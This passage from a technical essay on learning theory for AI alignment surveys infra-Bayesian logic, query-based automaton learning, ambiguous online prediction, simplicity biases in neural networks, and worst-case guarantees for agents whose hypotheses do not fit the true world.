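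In infra-Bayesian logic, statements correspond to such sets. Joining two statements with "and" gives the distributions that their sets have in common. Joining them with "or" gives both sets together with all mixtures of their members. Some familiar rules of logic therefore fail. Suppose A means that a coin always lands heads, B that it always lands tails, and C that it is fair. A fair coin is a mixture of the other two, so it satisfies "C and (A or B)". But no coin satisfies "(C and A) or (C and B)", even though the two statements are equivalent in ordinary logic.

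*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) shows how to describe partially observed MDPs in this way. A world with two states and two actions takes nine sentences, one for the starting state and eight for the transitions. The prior could give each finite list of sentences a weight that shrinks with the list's length, but it would have to exclude lists that contradict themselves. Other lists fit several worlds. The designer could exclude those too, or combine all the worlds that fit a list into a single hypothesis with a larger set of distributions.

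The full version of the logic also allows statements about statements, but nobody has found a consistent way to interpret it. The main difficulty is that the candidate interpretations require operations to be continuous, while a tiny change in the hypotheses can greatly change the result of operations such as "and". A simpler version, restricted to finite sets and without statements about statements, works and covers all the examples in *Infra-Bayesian Logic*. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there are hints that the simplest form, which only joins basic statements with "and" and "or", might be easier to compute with than its classical counterpart. The logic provides a measure of description length but does not yet guarantee that planning is fast.

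### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Since all three languages lack a learning method, Kosoy looks to a success in automata theory. Kearns and Valiant showed that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples, but Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that they are easy to learn if the learner can ask two kinds of question. It can choose an input and ask for the automaton's output, or it can propose an automaton and ask for a counterexample, an input on which the proposal gives the wrong output.

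A lamp that a button switches on and off illustrates Angluin's method. The learner first proposes an automaton with a single state, in which the lamp is always off, and gets one press as a counterexample. This shows that the states after no press and after one press are different. The learner tests two presses and finds the lamp off, then three and finds it on. Two presses appear to lead back to the start, so it proposes an automaton with two states, which is correct. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so an automaton with n states requires at most n − 1 of them. The number of questions of the first kind is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

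Kosoy mainly applies this to an agent that learns about computations. It can ask the first kind of question as often as it likes by running a program on an input of its choice. An agent in the physical world usually cannot restart the world to try another input.

Counterexamples are harder to get, because no teacher supplies them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two substitutes. If the inputs that matter come from a known distribution, the learner can test its proposal on random samples. If its task is to predict the answers to a series of questions, it can use its current proposal until a prediction is wrong, and this mistake is the counterexample. The number of mistakes is then polynomial in the number of states.

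Neither substitute helps an agent find a hidden password. For the 20-bit terminal, the first counterexample to the proposal "always locked" is the password, which the agent has no quick way to find. A predictor can be accurate without it, because "locked" is almost always the right answer, but an agent rewarded for opening the terminal needs it.

Another problem with string machines is that the number of questions grows with the number of states. The checker for period 20 has a short description as a chain but over a million states as a single automaton, so Angluin's guarantee allows millions of questions. Kosoy wants a method whose number of questions grows with the length of the description instead, but none is known for string machines in general.

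### Learning one part at a time

A learner could also build its model one part at a time. Until the model is complete, the learner has to predict some things correctly while leaving others open. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of prediction with such partial models. In one of its examples, the laws of physics and a moving car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but they do not determine what the driver will do.

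In this setting, a hypothesis h assigns to each situation x a set h(x) of possible outcomes. The learner sees x, predicts a set α, and then sees the actual outcome y. If h is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

The learner can make two kinds of mistake. It is overconfident if its predicted set leaves out the actual outcome, and underconfident if the set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Counting underconfidence as a mistake prevents the learner from succeeding by always predicting that anything may happen. However, the learner gets no direct signal that it has been underconfident, because it sees only what happened and not what was possible.

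Kosoy proves that, with finitely many possible outcomes, the smallest achievable number of mistakes can grow with the number of rounds N in only three ways. Depending on the class of hypotheses, it stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. Only the first and last occur in ordinary online prediction.

| Hypothesis class | Mistakes in N rounds | In a million rounds |
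|---|---|---|
| Ten hypotheses | At most 9 | At most 9 |
| One unknown situation, out of infinitely many, in which the outcome is always 1; elsewhere 0 or 1 | Order √N | Between 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Every possible rule, with infinitely many situations | N | 1,000,000 |

The following strategy achieves the middle case. In each situation, the learner predicts "0 or 1" until it has seen 1,000 ones and no zero there, and then predicts "1". In the special situation, it is underconfident 1,000 times and correct after that. In any other situation, it can be overconfident at most once, because a zero proves that the situation is not special. Each overconfident mistake comes only after 1,000 rounds in the same situation, so a million rounds contain fewer than 1,000 of them, and the total number of mistakes stays below 2,000.

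Missing feedback also makes finite classes harder to learn. In ordinary prediction, a learner using the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on a class of 1,024 hypotheses. In the ambiguous setting, Kosoy gives a class of the same size on which any deterministic learner can make 1,023 mistakes in about a million rounds. Hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified can therefore require far more data than their description length suggests.

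The theory assumes that the class contains the true hypothesis, and Kosoy reports that standard methods do not seem to extend to cases where it doesn't. Her algorithms are also far from feasible for large classes. The algorithm that makes the fewest possible mistakes has to examine every possible prediction and analyse all the remaining hypotheses in each round. The simpler algorithm, which achieves the √N rate, keeps a separate weight for each hypothesis.

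Kosoy says she has unpublished results showing that the quantity that determines the number of mistakes behaves well under some ways of splitting a hypothesis class into parts. But her attempts to turn this into efficient algorithms that learn part by part "haven't produced much so far", and she is now more optimistic about other approaches. One possibility is an easier version in which the learner predicts a single outcome instead of a set. The efficient predictors she published in 2026 have not yet led to a learner for any of the three languages above.

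## Deep neural networks as evidence that such a prior exists

No one has yet specified a hypothesis class that meets all four of Kosoy's requirements, but some researchers suspect that artificial neural networks already learn one. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that most reduces the network's error on examples. Almost nothing in this method, called gradient descent, is specific to any subject. Networks trained this way can classify photographs, play Go, predict the shapes of proteins and write computer code.

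### From success to a hypothesis class

This range of abilities is Kosoy's main reason to expect a class that is both feasible and rich. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she adds that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, may already serve as learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior. A rigorous theory of deep learning would then be another way to find that prior. She gives this route low priority because many academics already work on it and because a breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable.

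*Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), an essay by Zach Furman, goes further and proposes that training is a search for simple programs that explain the data, where a program is a computation built from small, reusable parts. One of his examples is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized these pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100%. The weights showed that the network now represented each number as a position on a circle and added numbers by adding angles.

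Researchers have found a similar structure in a network that classifies photographs. Its detector for dog heads combines the outputs of detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the network uses the same edge detectors to recognize many different objects.

Furman acknowledges that such clear results are very rare. He also identifies two gaps in the theory. First, nobody has a satisfactory definition of the program inside a network, and because weights change smoothly while programs do not, there is no obvious point at which one program turns into another. Second, nobody knows how gradient descent could find good programs without the exponential search that makes time-limited versions of Solomonoff's method infeasible.

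The argument from deep learning combines three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Some hypothesis class is both rich and feasible to learn.
2. Neural networks learn this class.
3. They succeed because they favour simple hypotheses.

The claim that a feasible class exists is almost trivial if any description of it will do, because the tasks that a given transformer can learn from a billion examples form such a class by definition. A useful description would not mention the transformer, and would let us prove a regret bound or determine in advance whether a new task belongs to the class. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging, but nobody has yet described the class in this way.

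### A bias towards simple functions

Large networks can represent useless functions as well as useful ones. In a 2017 experiment that Furman describes, an image classifier trained on correctly labelled photographs did well on new ones. The same network could memorize the training photographs with random labels, but this didn't help it classify new ones. Since the network can memorize, something other than its capacity must lead it to a function that generalizes when the labels are correct.

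In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran a three-part experiment to test whether this something is a preference for simplicity. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so we can write it as a string of 128 bits, and there are about 3 × 10^38 of them.

1. They gave a network random weights and recorded which function it computed. They repeated this 100 million times to estimate the probability of each function before training, which serves as the network's prior.
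2. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all of them right, starting from 1,000 different sets of random weights.
3. They tested each trained network on the other 64 inputs.

A few simple functions came up many times in the 100 million samples. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already found this bias with a smaller network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as it does under the Solomonoff prior.

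The new experiment also varied the strength of the bias, which earlier studies could not change much. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias by making complex functions more likely. Networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on the 64 test inputs when the target function was simple, and both kinds of network did badly when it was very complex. For comparison, about 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given set of 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

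The bias has to be strong because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. In the experiment, the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough to prevent overfitting.

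Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks would find, using an approximate version of Bayes' rule:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m.

Here P(K) is the probability that an untrained network computes a function of complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions of that complexity. According to this formula, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. The formula's predictions matched the trained networks well for different targets and amounts of data. This suggests that, at least on these tasks, most of the bias comes from how weights determine functions, and gradient descent adds little.

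Similar patterns appeared with images. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs made more errors when drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakened their bias. These networks are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is indirect.

It is uncertain how closely this bias resembles a preference for short programs. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the experiments used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which mainly detects repetition. By this measure, the output of a pseudorandom generator looks complex even though a short program can produce it. A bias towards strings that a fast method can compress would give a different prior from a bias towards short programs, though it might be better suited to efficient learning. Mingard and colleagues also expect networks to have many other useful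 biases, and expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from these.

### Networks trained on random programs

A network can also acquire a prior from its training data. Suppose it learns to predict sequences from many sources, each source drawn at random from some distribution. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture that uses this distribution as its prior. If the sources are random programs with limits on length and running time, this mixture is a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior.

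In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained five types of neural network, in three sizes, to predict the output of random programs. They wrote a small programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, producing outputs of at most 256 symbols. For comparison, they trained other networks on random context trees and on a mixture of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

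| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New sequences from context trees | The largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian mixture, and the largest LSTM came close |
| Output of new random programs | Larger networks did better, and all beat a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss |
| The 15 algorithmic tasks, after training only on random programs | Transformers improved slightly |
| Sequences of 1,024 symbols | Transformers failed, while LSTMs did better |

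An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. The result for context trees is the clearest because the exact answer is available. The transformer's predictions overlapped with those of an algorithm that computes the sum over trees, although nobody programmed that sum into the transformer.

The evidence for random programs is weaker. Beating a loose bound doesn't show how close a network comes to the ideal. A predictor that has found the rule behind a sequence can continue it to any length, so the transformers' failure on longer sequences suggests that they learned something tied to the length of their training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that training converges to the Solomonoff prior as the limits on the programs grow, but only if the network can represent the right predictor and training can find it. They call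 these assumptions unrealistic, and they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method.

A network that is close to the exact mixture on average may still be far from it in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the network's error in each environment. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's average total log loss exceeds that of the exact mixture. In an environment with prior weight w, the exact mixture has a total squared error of at most order log(1/w). The bound for the network has an additional term of order η/w, which is very large when w is small.

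The following construction shows that the extra term is unavoidable. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and some string has probability 2^(−20) under the mixture. We change the exact predictor so that, after this string, it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the next 10,485 bits along one particular continuation. Because the string is so rare, the change increases the average loss by at most 0.01 bits. But if an environment always produces this string and continuation, each changed prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error, which totals more than 5,000. If the environment's prior weight is also about 2^(−20), the exact mixture's total squared error there is at most about 14.

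When Li and Teng average over environments according to the prior, the excess error is only of order η. Benchmark scores are also averages, so they can be high even if a network does badly in rare environments. Kosoy's fourth requirement is low regret under every hypothesis, and good average results are only weak evidence of that. By the same analysis, trainers can partly remedy this by showing the network more examples of rare but important tasks. If the test distribution gives no environment more than C times its weight in training, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη.

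### Compositional sparsity

If networks do learn a special class of functions, its members should share some property. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose compositional sparsity. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if we can build it by composing a number of smaller functions that is polynomial in d, each of which depends on at most a small constant number of variables. An example is a dog detector that combines a few part detectors, each of which combines a few edge detectors.

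This property explains why deep networks can be compact. A network with a single hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) weights to approximate such a function to within ε. A deep network whose connections follow the structure of the function needs only about d/ε². For d = 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these estimates give 10^20 weights for the shallow network and 2,000 for the deep one.

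Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. For inputs of a fixed size, any polynomial-time program can be turned into a circuit with polynomially many gates, each reading only a few bits. Deep networks of reasonable size can therefore represent every function that a computer can feasibly calculate, which is all that a prior limited to feasible computation needs to cover.

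However, the theorem is too general to explain learning. The compositionally sparse functions amount to the programs that run in polynomial time, so they include pseudorandom functions. Compositional sparsity therefore does not separate what networks can learn from what they cannot. Danhofer and colleagues agree that the property is not sufficient for learning, and their slides list "Which functions are efficiently learnable?" as an open question.

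### What gradient descent can and cannot learn

Parities are simple functions that gradient descent can fail to learn. In the noise-free version of the noisy parity problem, each input is 100 random bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at k secret positions. A learner that has found nine out of ten secret positions still gets only half of the answers right, so its error rate does not fall as it gets closer.

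According to the discussion that follows *Deep learning as program synthesis*, the first gradients contain a weak signal about the secret set, but it shrinks exponentially as k grows. An ordinary network needs close to 100^k steps, which is about a million for k = 3 and 10^20 for k = 10. One commenter recalls a similar experiment in which networks had to compute the parity of the answers to k easy questions about images. Networks trained only on the final answers stopped learning at about k = 4, but those also trained on the answers to the separate questions succeeded up to k = 20.

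A different algorithm can easily learn parities without noise. Each example is a linear equation in 100 unknowns, so slightly more than 100 examples usually determine the secret set, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly. The class that gradient descent learns therefore leaves out some functions that can be learned efficiently. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that gradient descent on small batches of examples can in principle learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn, including parities. But their proof relies on a network specially constructed so that training simulates that algorithm, so we can conclude little from it about the networks people use, which start from random weights.

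Gradient descent does much better when a function can be learned in stages. A staircase function is a sum of parities, each of which adds one position to the one before. With bits written as +1 and −1, a short example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first term depends on a single bit, so the network can find it easily. Once it has found x₁, the second term becomes easy to detect, and then the third. Finding ten secret positions out of 100 this way takes about ten searches through 100 candidates, while a single parity of ten positions has about 17 trillion possible secret sets. Danhofer and colleagues report a 2021 proof that suitably designed networks can learn staircase functions in polynomial time if gradient descent trains them layer by layer.

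Training a neural network is only partly analogous to Bayesian learning. Furman points out that some settings of a network's weights compute pseudorandom functions, so a Bayesian learner with a prior over weights would find them, but gradient descent would not. What a network learns early can also affect what it is able to learn later. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the evidence, so no prior over functions can fully describe how a network learns.

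### Learning from intermediate steps

A function that is hard to learn from final answers may be easy to learn from worked examples. Suppose the secret set contains 50 of the 100 positions, far too many for gradient descent to learn from final answers alone. If each example also shows the running answer after every position, about ten examples are usually enough to identify the whole set. The running answer flips exactly when the current bit is a one and its position is in the secret set, so each bit that is a one shows whether its position is in the set.

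More generally, Danhofer and colleagues argue that any function computable in polynomial time can be learned if there are training data for each of the small functions that make it up. They note that this is essentially equivalent to a 2023 theorem by Malach. Malach proved that for every such function, there is a set of training data from which even a very simple model can learn to compute it by predicting one symbol after another. Joshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the same rule produces every step, the number of examples needed can be independent of the number of steps.

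Even pseudorandom functions become learnable this way, because the data now include the intermediate results that a cipher hides. The data are more informative, though the class of functions is just as large. This may explain part of the success of language models, because people often write down their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that step-by-step reasoning helps models in the same way, by dividing a hard problem into parts that they can learn separately. But an agent can rarely observe the intermediate steps of natural processes, so in an unfamiliar environment it may have to learn from outcomes alone.

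### Does the prior come from the network, the data or the world?

Neural networks seem to need far more data than people, which is surprising if networks start with a prior that suits the real world. A large language model, for example, trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. But training may consist mostly of building the prior. The transformer in the context-tree experiment processed 64 million sequences during training, but afterwards it learned each new source from at most 256 symbols, about as efficiently as exact Bayesian inference. Evolution may have given people much of their prior in a similar way.

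This reply works only for the trained network. Kosoy's fourth requirement concerns a learner that starts with only its prior. If that learner is the untrained network, all 64 million sequences count as data it needs.

The useful prior probably comes from both the training data and the architecture. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that people wrote the data for language models, so the data fit the tasks people care about, whereas random programs rarely do. But the networks that learned seven-bit functions and handwritten digits had no earlier training, and their initial bias still made a large difference. Even if the prior comes mainly from the data, a learner must still extract it in feasible time. That learner needs a suitable hypothesis class of its own, though its task is easier if the data include intermediate steps.

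Networks may also succeed because of some feature of our world that nobody has formalized. The no-free-lunch principle implies that a preference for simplicity can fully explain their success only if real tasks tend to have simple solutions. Furman agrees that this tendency still needs an explanation. Compositional sparsity is too broad to provide one. A narrower explanation is that real tasks resemble staircases, in which each discovery makes the next one easier, but no one has shown that this holds for photographs or language.

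Kosoy asks for models that apply to the real world, so it would not matter for her purposes if the prior worked only in worlds like ours. But a designer cannot build a feature of our world into a formal prior, or prove a regret bound that depends on it, until someone has identified that feature. The practical success of deep neural networks therefore makes it more plausible that a suitable class exists, but reveals little about what the class contains.

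Most of this evidence also concerns prediction. Furman is confident that his hypothesis holds for networks that learn from labelled examples or predict text, but less confident that it holds for reinforcement learning. An agent has to explore and plan as well as predict, and exploration can be hard even when prediction is easy. Networks have learned to act very well in some settings, such as Go, but a program learning Go can start a new game after every loss, so none of its mistakes is a trap it can't recover from.

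## How to tell whether a new formalism is progress

A new formalism can contain good mathematics without helping researchers find a usable prior, and the success of deep learning does not show them how to recognize a good proposal. The following five tests would help, because a formalism could clearly fail each of them.

| Test | What a formalism has to provide | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A theorem that finding a near-optimal policy takes time polynomial in description length | Kosoy's third requirement |
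| Learning | A feasible learner with a regret bound for a class strictly richer than those already covered | Kosoy's fourth requirement; the comparison with known classes is an inference |
| Contents | A proof that the class contains useful models and no hidden pseudorandom generators | Inferred from the richness requirement and the cryptographic results |
| Misfit | A guarantee for true environments outside the class | Research on nonrealizability |
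| Prediction | A claim about real learners that an experiment could refute | Inferred from the use of deep learning as evidence |

A formalism can pass some of these tests trivially. Full transition tables, for example, pass the planning test only because their descriptions are so long. The theorem is informative only for worlds with far more states than their descriptions have bits. Polytope-MDPs pass in this stronger sense if their rewards are restricted, but they fail the learning test because they have no regret bound. A formalism can also pass the learning test trivially by adding one environment to a known class, which makes the class strictly richer. A convincing addition would be a large family of environments for which every known method needs exponential time.

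A formalism that passes the learning test would also pass half of the contents test. If a fast learner predicts well under every hypothesis in a class, the class cannot contain a secure pseudorandom generator, because the learner would break it. The contents test is most useful before anyone has found a learner. If a language can express a generator with a hidden seed, no fast learner can have a strong regret bound for it, so a designer can stop looking for one. The exception is a bound like Kosoy's epistemic one, which allows enough time to guess the seed. As for useful models, no theorem can establish that a model fits the world, but a designer can prove that models already in use have short descriptions in the new language.

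The prediction test applies to any claim that neural networks learn a particular class of tasks. Suppose two tasks have equally long descriptions, but only one belongs to the class. The theory should let us predict, before any training, which one a network will learn. Parities and staircase functions would be a good pair if researchers didn't already know how networks do on them.

### A world larger than the agent

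The misfit test is unavoidable because an agent can usually plan only with hypotheses it can simulate, and the real world, which includes the agent's own hardware, is too large to simulate. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Sydney, Kosoy writes that, except in toy problems, almost every real-world phenomenon lies outside the learner's effective hypothesis class.

More computing power would not remove the problem. Suppose an agent had an exact model of a world that included the agent itself. It could predict its next action and then do something else, contradicting the assumption that the model is exact. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, applies the same reasoning to two agents, Omega and Bob. If Omega can model Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega perfectly, because his model of Omega would have to include a perfect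 model of himself.

A reader of that introduction objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are NP-hard to compute. But a learner that can choose the network can tell which function it is by submitting ten points with every pair joined. The first function returns 10 and the second returns 1.

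The objection is correct, but such classes are rare. A reply in the same discussion calls it extremely implausible that a designer could specify a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. Identifying the right function is also only limited help to an agent that cannot compute the function's values.

### Simple patterns that fool good learners

A learner with a broad enough hypothesis class sometimes does reasonably well even when the truth lies outside that class. Suppose a learner assumes it is watching flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips actually alternate, this probability approaches 1/2, which is the prediction of the best hypothesis in the class.

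But suppose the flips come in blocks of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that the learner never settles on a good approximation. At the end of each block, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next block consists entirely of the other side. If it always guesses the side it considers more likely, it is wrong for about the first third of every block.

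An agent that acts can do worse. The earlier examples of policies that have low regret within their class but fail on alternating observations or the square-free numbers come from David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Matolcsi adds that a little noise does not prevent this failure. A policy can fail in the same way on every history with roughly as many zeros as ones and few repeated symbols, because such histories are also very unlikely under any bandit. Sequences that cause the failure can be simple enough to occur naturally, and the regret bound permits it only because every hypothesis in the class makes them improbable.

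An exactly Bayes-optimal agent never takes an action that is worse than another whatever it observes, provided it knows that its actions cannot affect its observations and its prior gives every finite sequence of observations some probability. It loses this protection if it thinks its actions might affect its observations. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain step. The promise is false, and a new message then names a later step. Matolcsi describes a prior under which only hypotheses in which the promises are true make such messages likely. The Bayes-optimal agent then obeys for a fixed share of its life, however long it lives, even though no hypothesis in its class contains a trap.

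### Regular bits in an irregular sequence

The Morse code example needs a contrived prior, so it leaves open whether the Solomonoff prior has similar weaknesses. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable rule. A child would soon predict the even bits, but the usual error bound for the Solomonoff prior does not apply because it requires a computable source for the whole sequence.

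The predictor provably learns the even bits if its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to sum to 1. The same holds for any pattern that an algorithm can check, including patterns that determine only some of the bits.

1. Take the programs that print the sequence so far followed by a wrong bit. Since the pattern is computable, we can detect the wrong bit and cut off each program's output there.
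2. The shortened programs behave like programs that print one finite string and halt. The weight of the wrong continuation is therefore at most a constant times the total weight of the halting programs that print it.
3. Changing the last bit of a string adds only a constant to the length of its shortest halting program, so the halting programs that print the correct continuation have about the same total weight.
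4. Along any infinite sequence, halting programs have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print the sequence so far. The probability of the wrong bit therefore tends to zero.

The theorem fails without rescaling. The ordinary Solomonoff prior gives some probability to the sequence ending, and Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the prior's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

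The last step relied on an unpublished result, and the proof gave no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of that result and derive the first rates by a different method. Let k be the length of a program that checks the pattern. The table compares their bounds on the total squared error on the bits the pattern determines with the standard bound for a sequence that is computable as a whole. The numbers for k = 100 ignore constants in the second and third rows.

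| What has a k-bit description | Bound on total squared error | For k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the whole sequence | 0.347 k | 35 |
| A classifier with a fixed time limit; its inputs are arbitrary | Order k³ (log k)⁴ | 2 billion |
| Any computable pattern; the other bits are arbitrary | Order k⁴ · 4^k | 10^68 |

A classifier here is a rule that labels each input 0 or 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of separating black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complex, so the bound in the first row would be useless. Their bound for classifiers depends only on the rule. It is polynomial because the proof sorts the predictions of about 2^k classifiers into only k layers. Each layer follows the majority label of the remaining classifiers, much as the halving algorithm does.

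They do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for patterns in general. They show that for some patterns the sum of the errors themselves grows without limit, though very slowly.

Random patterns are harder still. If each even-numbered bit is a 1 with probability 2/3 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, nobody knows whether the Solomonoff predictor always learns the right probability. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that a related predictor learns it. That predictor uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The proof does not resolve the question for the ordinary predictor.

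The Solomonoff prior therefore passes a limited version of the misfit test. These results concern prediction, and Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent that uses the prior to maximize reward would learn to avoid an action that is always worse. A feasible prior has far fewer hypotheses, so a theorem about all programs would not apply to it.

### Preparing for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism addresses the misfit test by changing what a hypothesis is. Kosoy says in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview, that solving the problem of nonrealizability was the purpose of the theory. Its hypotheses, each of which allows a whole set of environments, are called laws. The value of a policy π under a law Λ is its expected reward in the worst environment that the law allows:

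V(π, Λ) = min over μ in Λ of E[reward of π in μ].

The regret of π under Λ is the highest value any policy can achieve, minus V(π, Λ). A good learner has low regret under every law in its class. If the true environment satisfies at least one of these laws, the learner eventually earns at least about as much as that law guarantees, even if the class contains no full description of the environment. For example, the law "every even bit repeats the bit before it" covers every sequence that Lattimore and colleagues considered, whatever its odd bits are.

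*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the value of this caution with a bet. Omega asks Bob one of two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. If Bob bets, he wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. He thinks his answer has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega can predict both the correct answers and Bob's, and picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever bets she makes, some way of choosing gives her an expected loss, so she declines.

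A bandit with laws shows how such an agent can learn. Suppose the left arm pays a coin with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the right arm pays one with a probability between 0.3 and 1, and an adversary may choose new probabilities within these ranges on every pull. The best guarantee is an average of 0.6 coins per pull, from the left arm. An agent that does not know the ranges can pull the arm with the higher average payoff so far on most turns, and try the other less and less often. If the adversary makes the right arm pay well for a while and then reduces its payoff, the agent switches to the left arm once the right arm's average falls below the left arm's. The left arm's average stays at about 0.6 or more in the long run, so the agent's average reward approaches at least 0.6.

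Matolcsi uses this argument to prove that every class of such bandits is learnable. He also reports Kosoy's more general theorem, which covers laws with finitely many hidden states if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy treats the bandit case as a game between the agent and an adversary, and measures regret against the value of the game. She gives an algorithm with a regret bound for certain classes loosely analogous to linear bandits, and proves lower bounds for some special cases. According to Matolcsi, her rates are similar to those for ordinary bandits. Preparing for the worst case therefore does not seem to require much more data, at least for bandits.

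These results do not show that the computation is feasible. A regret bound counts the agent's steps in the world but does not limit how much the agent computes between them. Extending the decision-estimation coefficient to sets of distributions would not change this, because the coefficient measures only how much data is needed. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy over a prior on laws is usually intractable, as it is for ordinary priors.

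Kosoy's theorem for hidden states also permits extremely slow learning. A cipher that encrypts a counter with a 128-bit key has finitely many states, so the class contains it, and the theorem's guarantee holds even if the agent needs 2^128 steps to find the key. Infra-Bayesianism has learnability results for classes strictly richer than the corresponding ordinary ones. But this general class fails the contents test, and the theorem does not provide the feasible learner that the learning test requires.

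### How detailed the laws have to be

The guarantee is only as strong as the best law that the true environment satisfies. Classes of bandit laws still fail on alternating observations. Suppose the agent loses one coin whenever it observes a 1, and another 0.1 whenever it takes the worse action. If a law keeps the probability of a 1 below some limit short of certainty, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely. If the law lets the adversary produce a 1 every time, doing so hurts the agent more than alternating to trick it into losing another 0.1. The flaw adds almost no regret in either case, so the bound allows it.

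Laws with hidden states do better. Matolcsi returns to the square-free numbers and considers a law that puts a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest unconstrained. Under this law, the sequence that is worst for the agent has ones in two-thirds of its positions. The square-free sequence has ones in 6/π², or about 0.608, of its positions, so an adversary that produced it would give up 0.059 coins per step but gain 0.1 if the agent took the worse action. An agent with low regret under this law therefore cannot be led into the worse action by the square-free sequence.

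The same law would not prevent a mistake that loses only 0.05, but a more detailed law would. The table shows how much detail is needed.

| Positions that must hold a 0 | States needed to keep track | Prevents mistakes that cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 and 9 | 36 | 0.059 per step |
| Also multiples of 25 | 900 | 0.032 per step |
| Also multiples of 49 | 44,100 | 0.019 per step |

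Each refinement prevents smaller mistakes than the last, but the number of states grows much faster than the precision. A compact language could describe these laws as combinations of small clocks, but someone would still have to show that learning and planning with these descriptions are feasible.

Matolcsi's main criticism is that unexpected good luck can make the guarantee worthless. Suppose a law specifies only that touching a hot stove reduces reward by 0.1. In the worst case, the rest of the world provides no reward, so the law guarantees 0 to an agent that avoids the stove. If the world provides 0.5 per step, an agent that always touches the stove still gets 0.4, well above the guarantee, so low regret under this law does not rule out that behavior.

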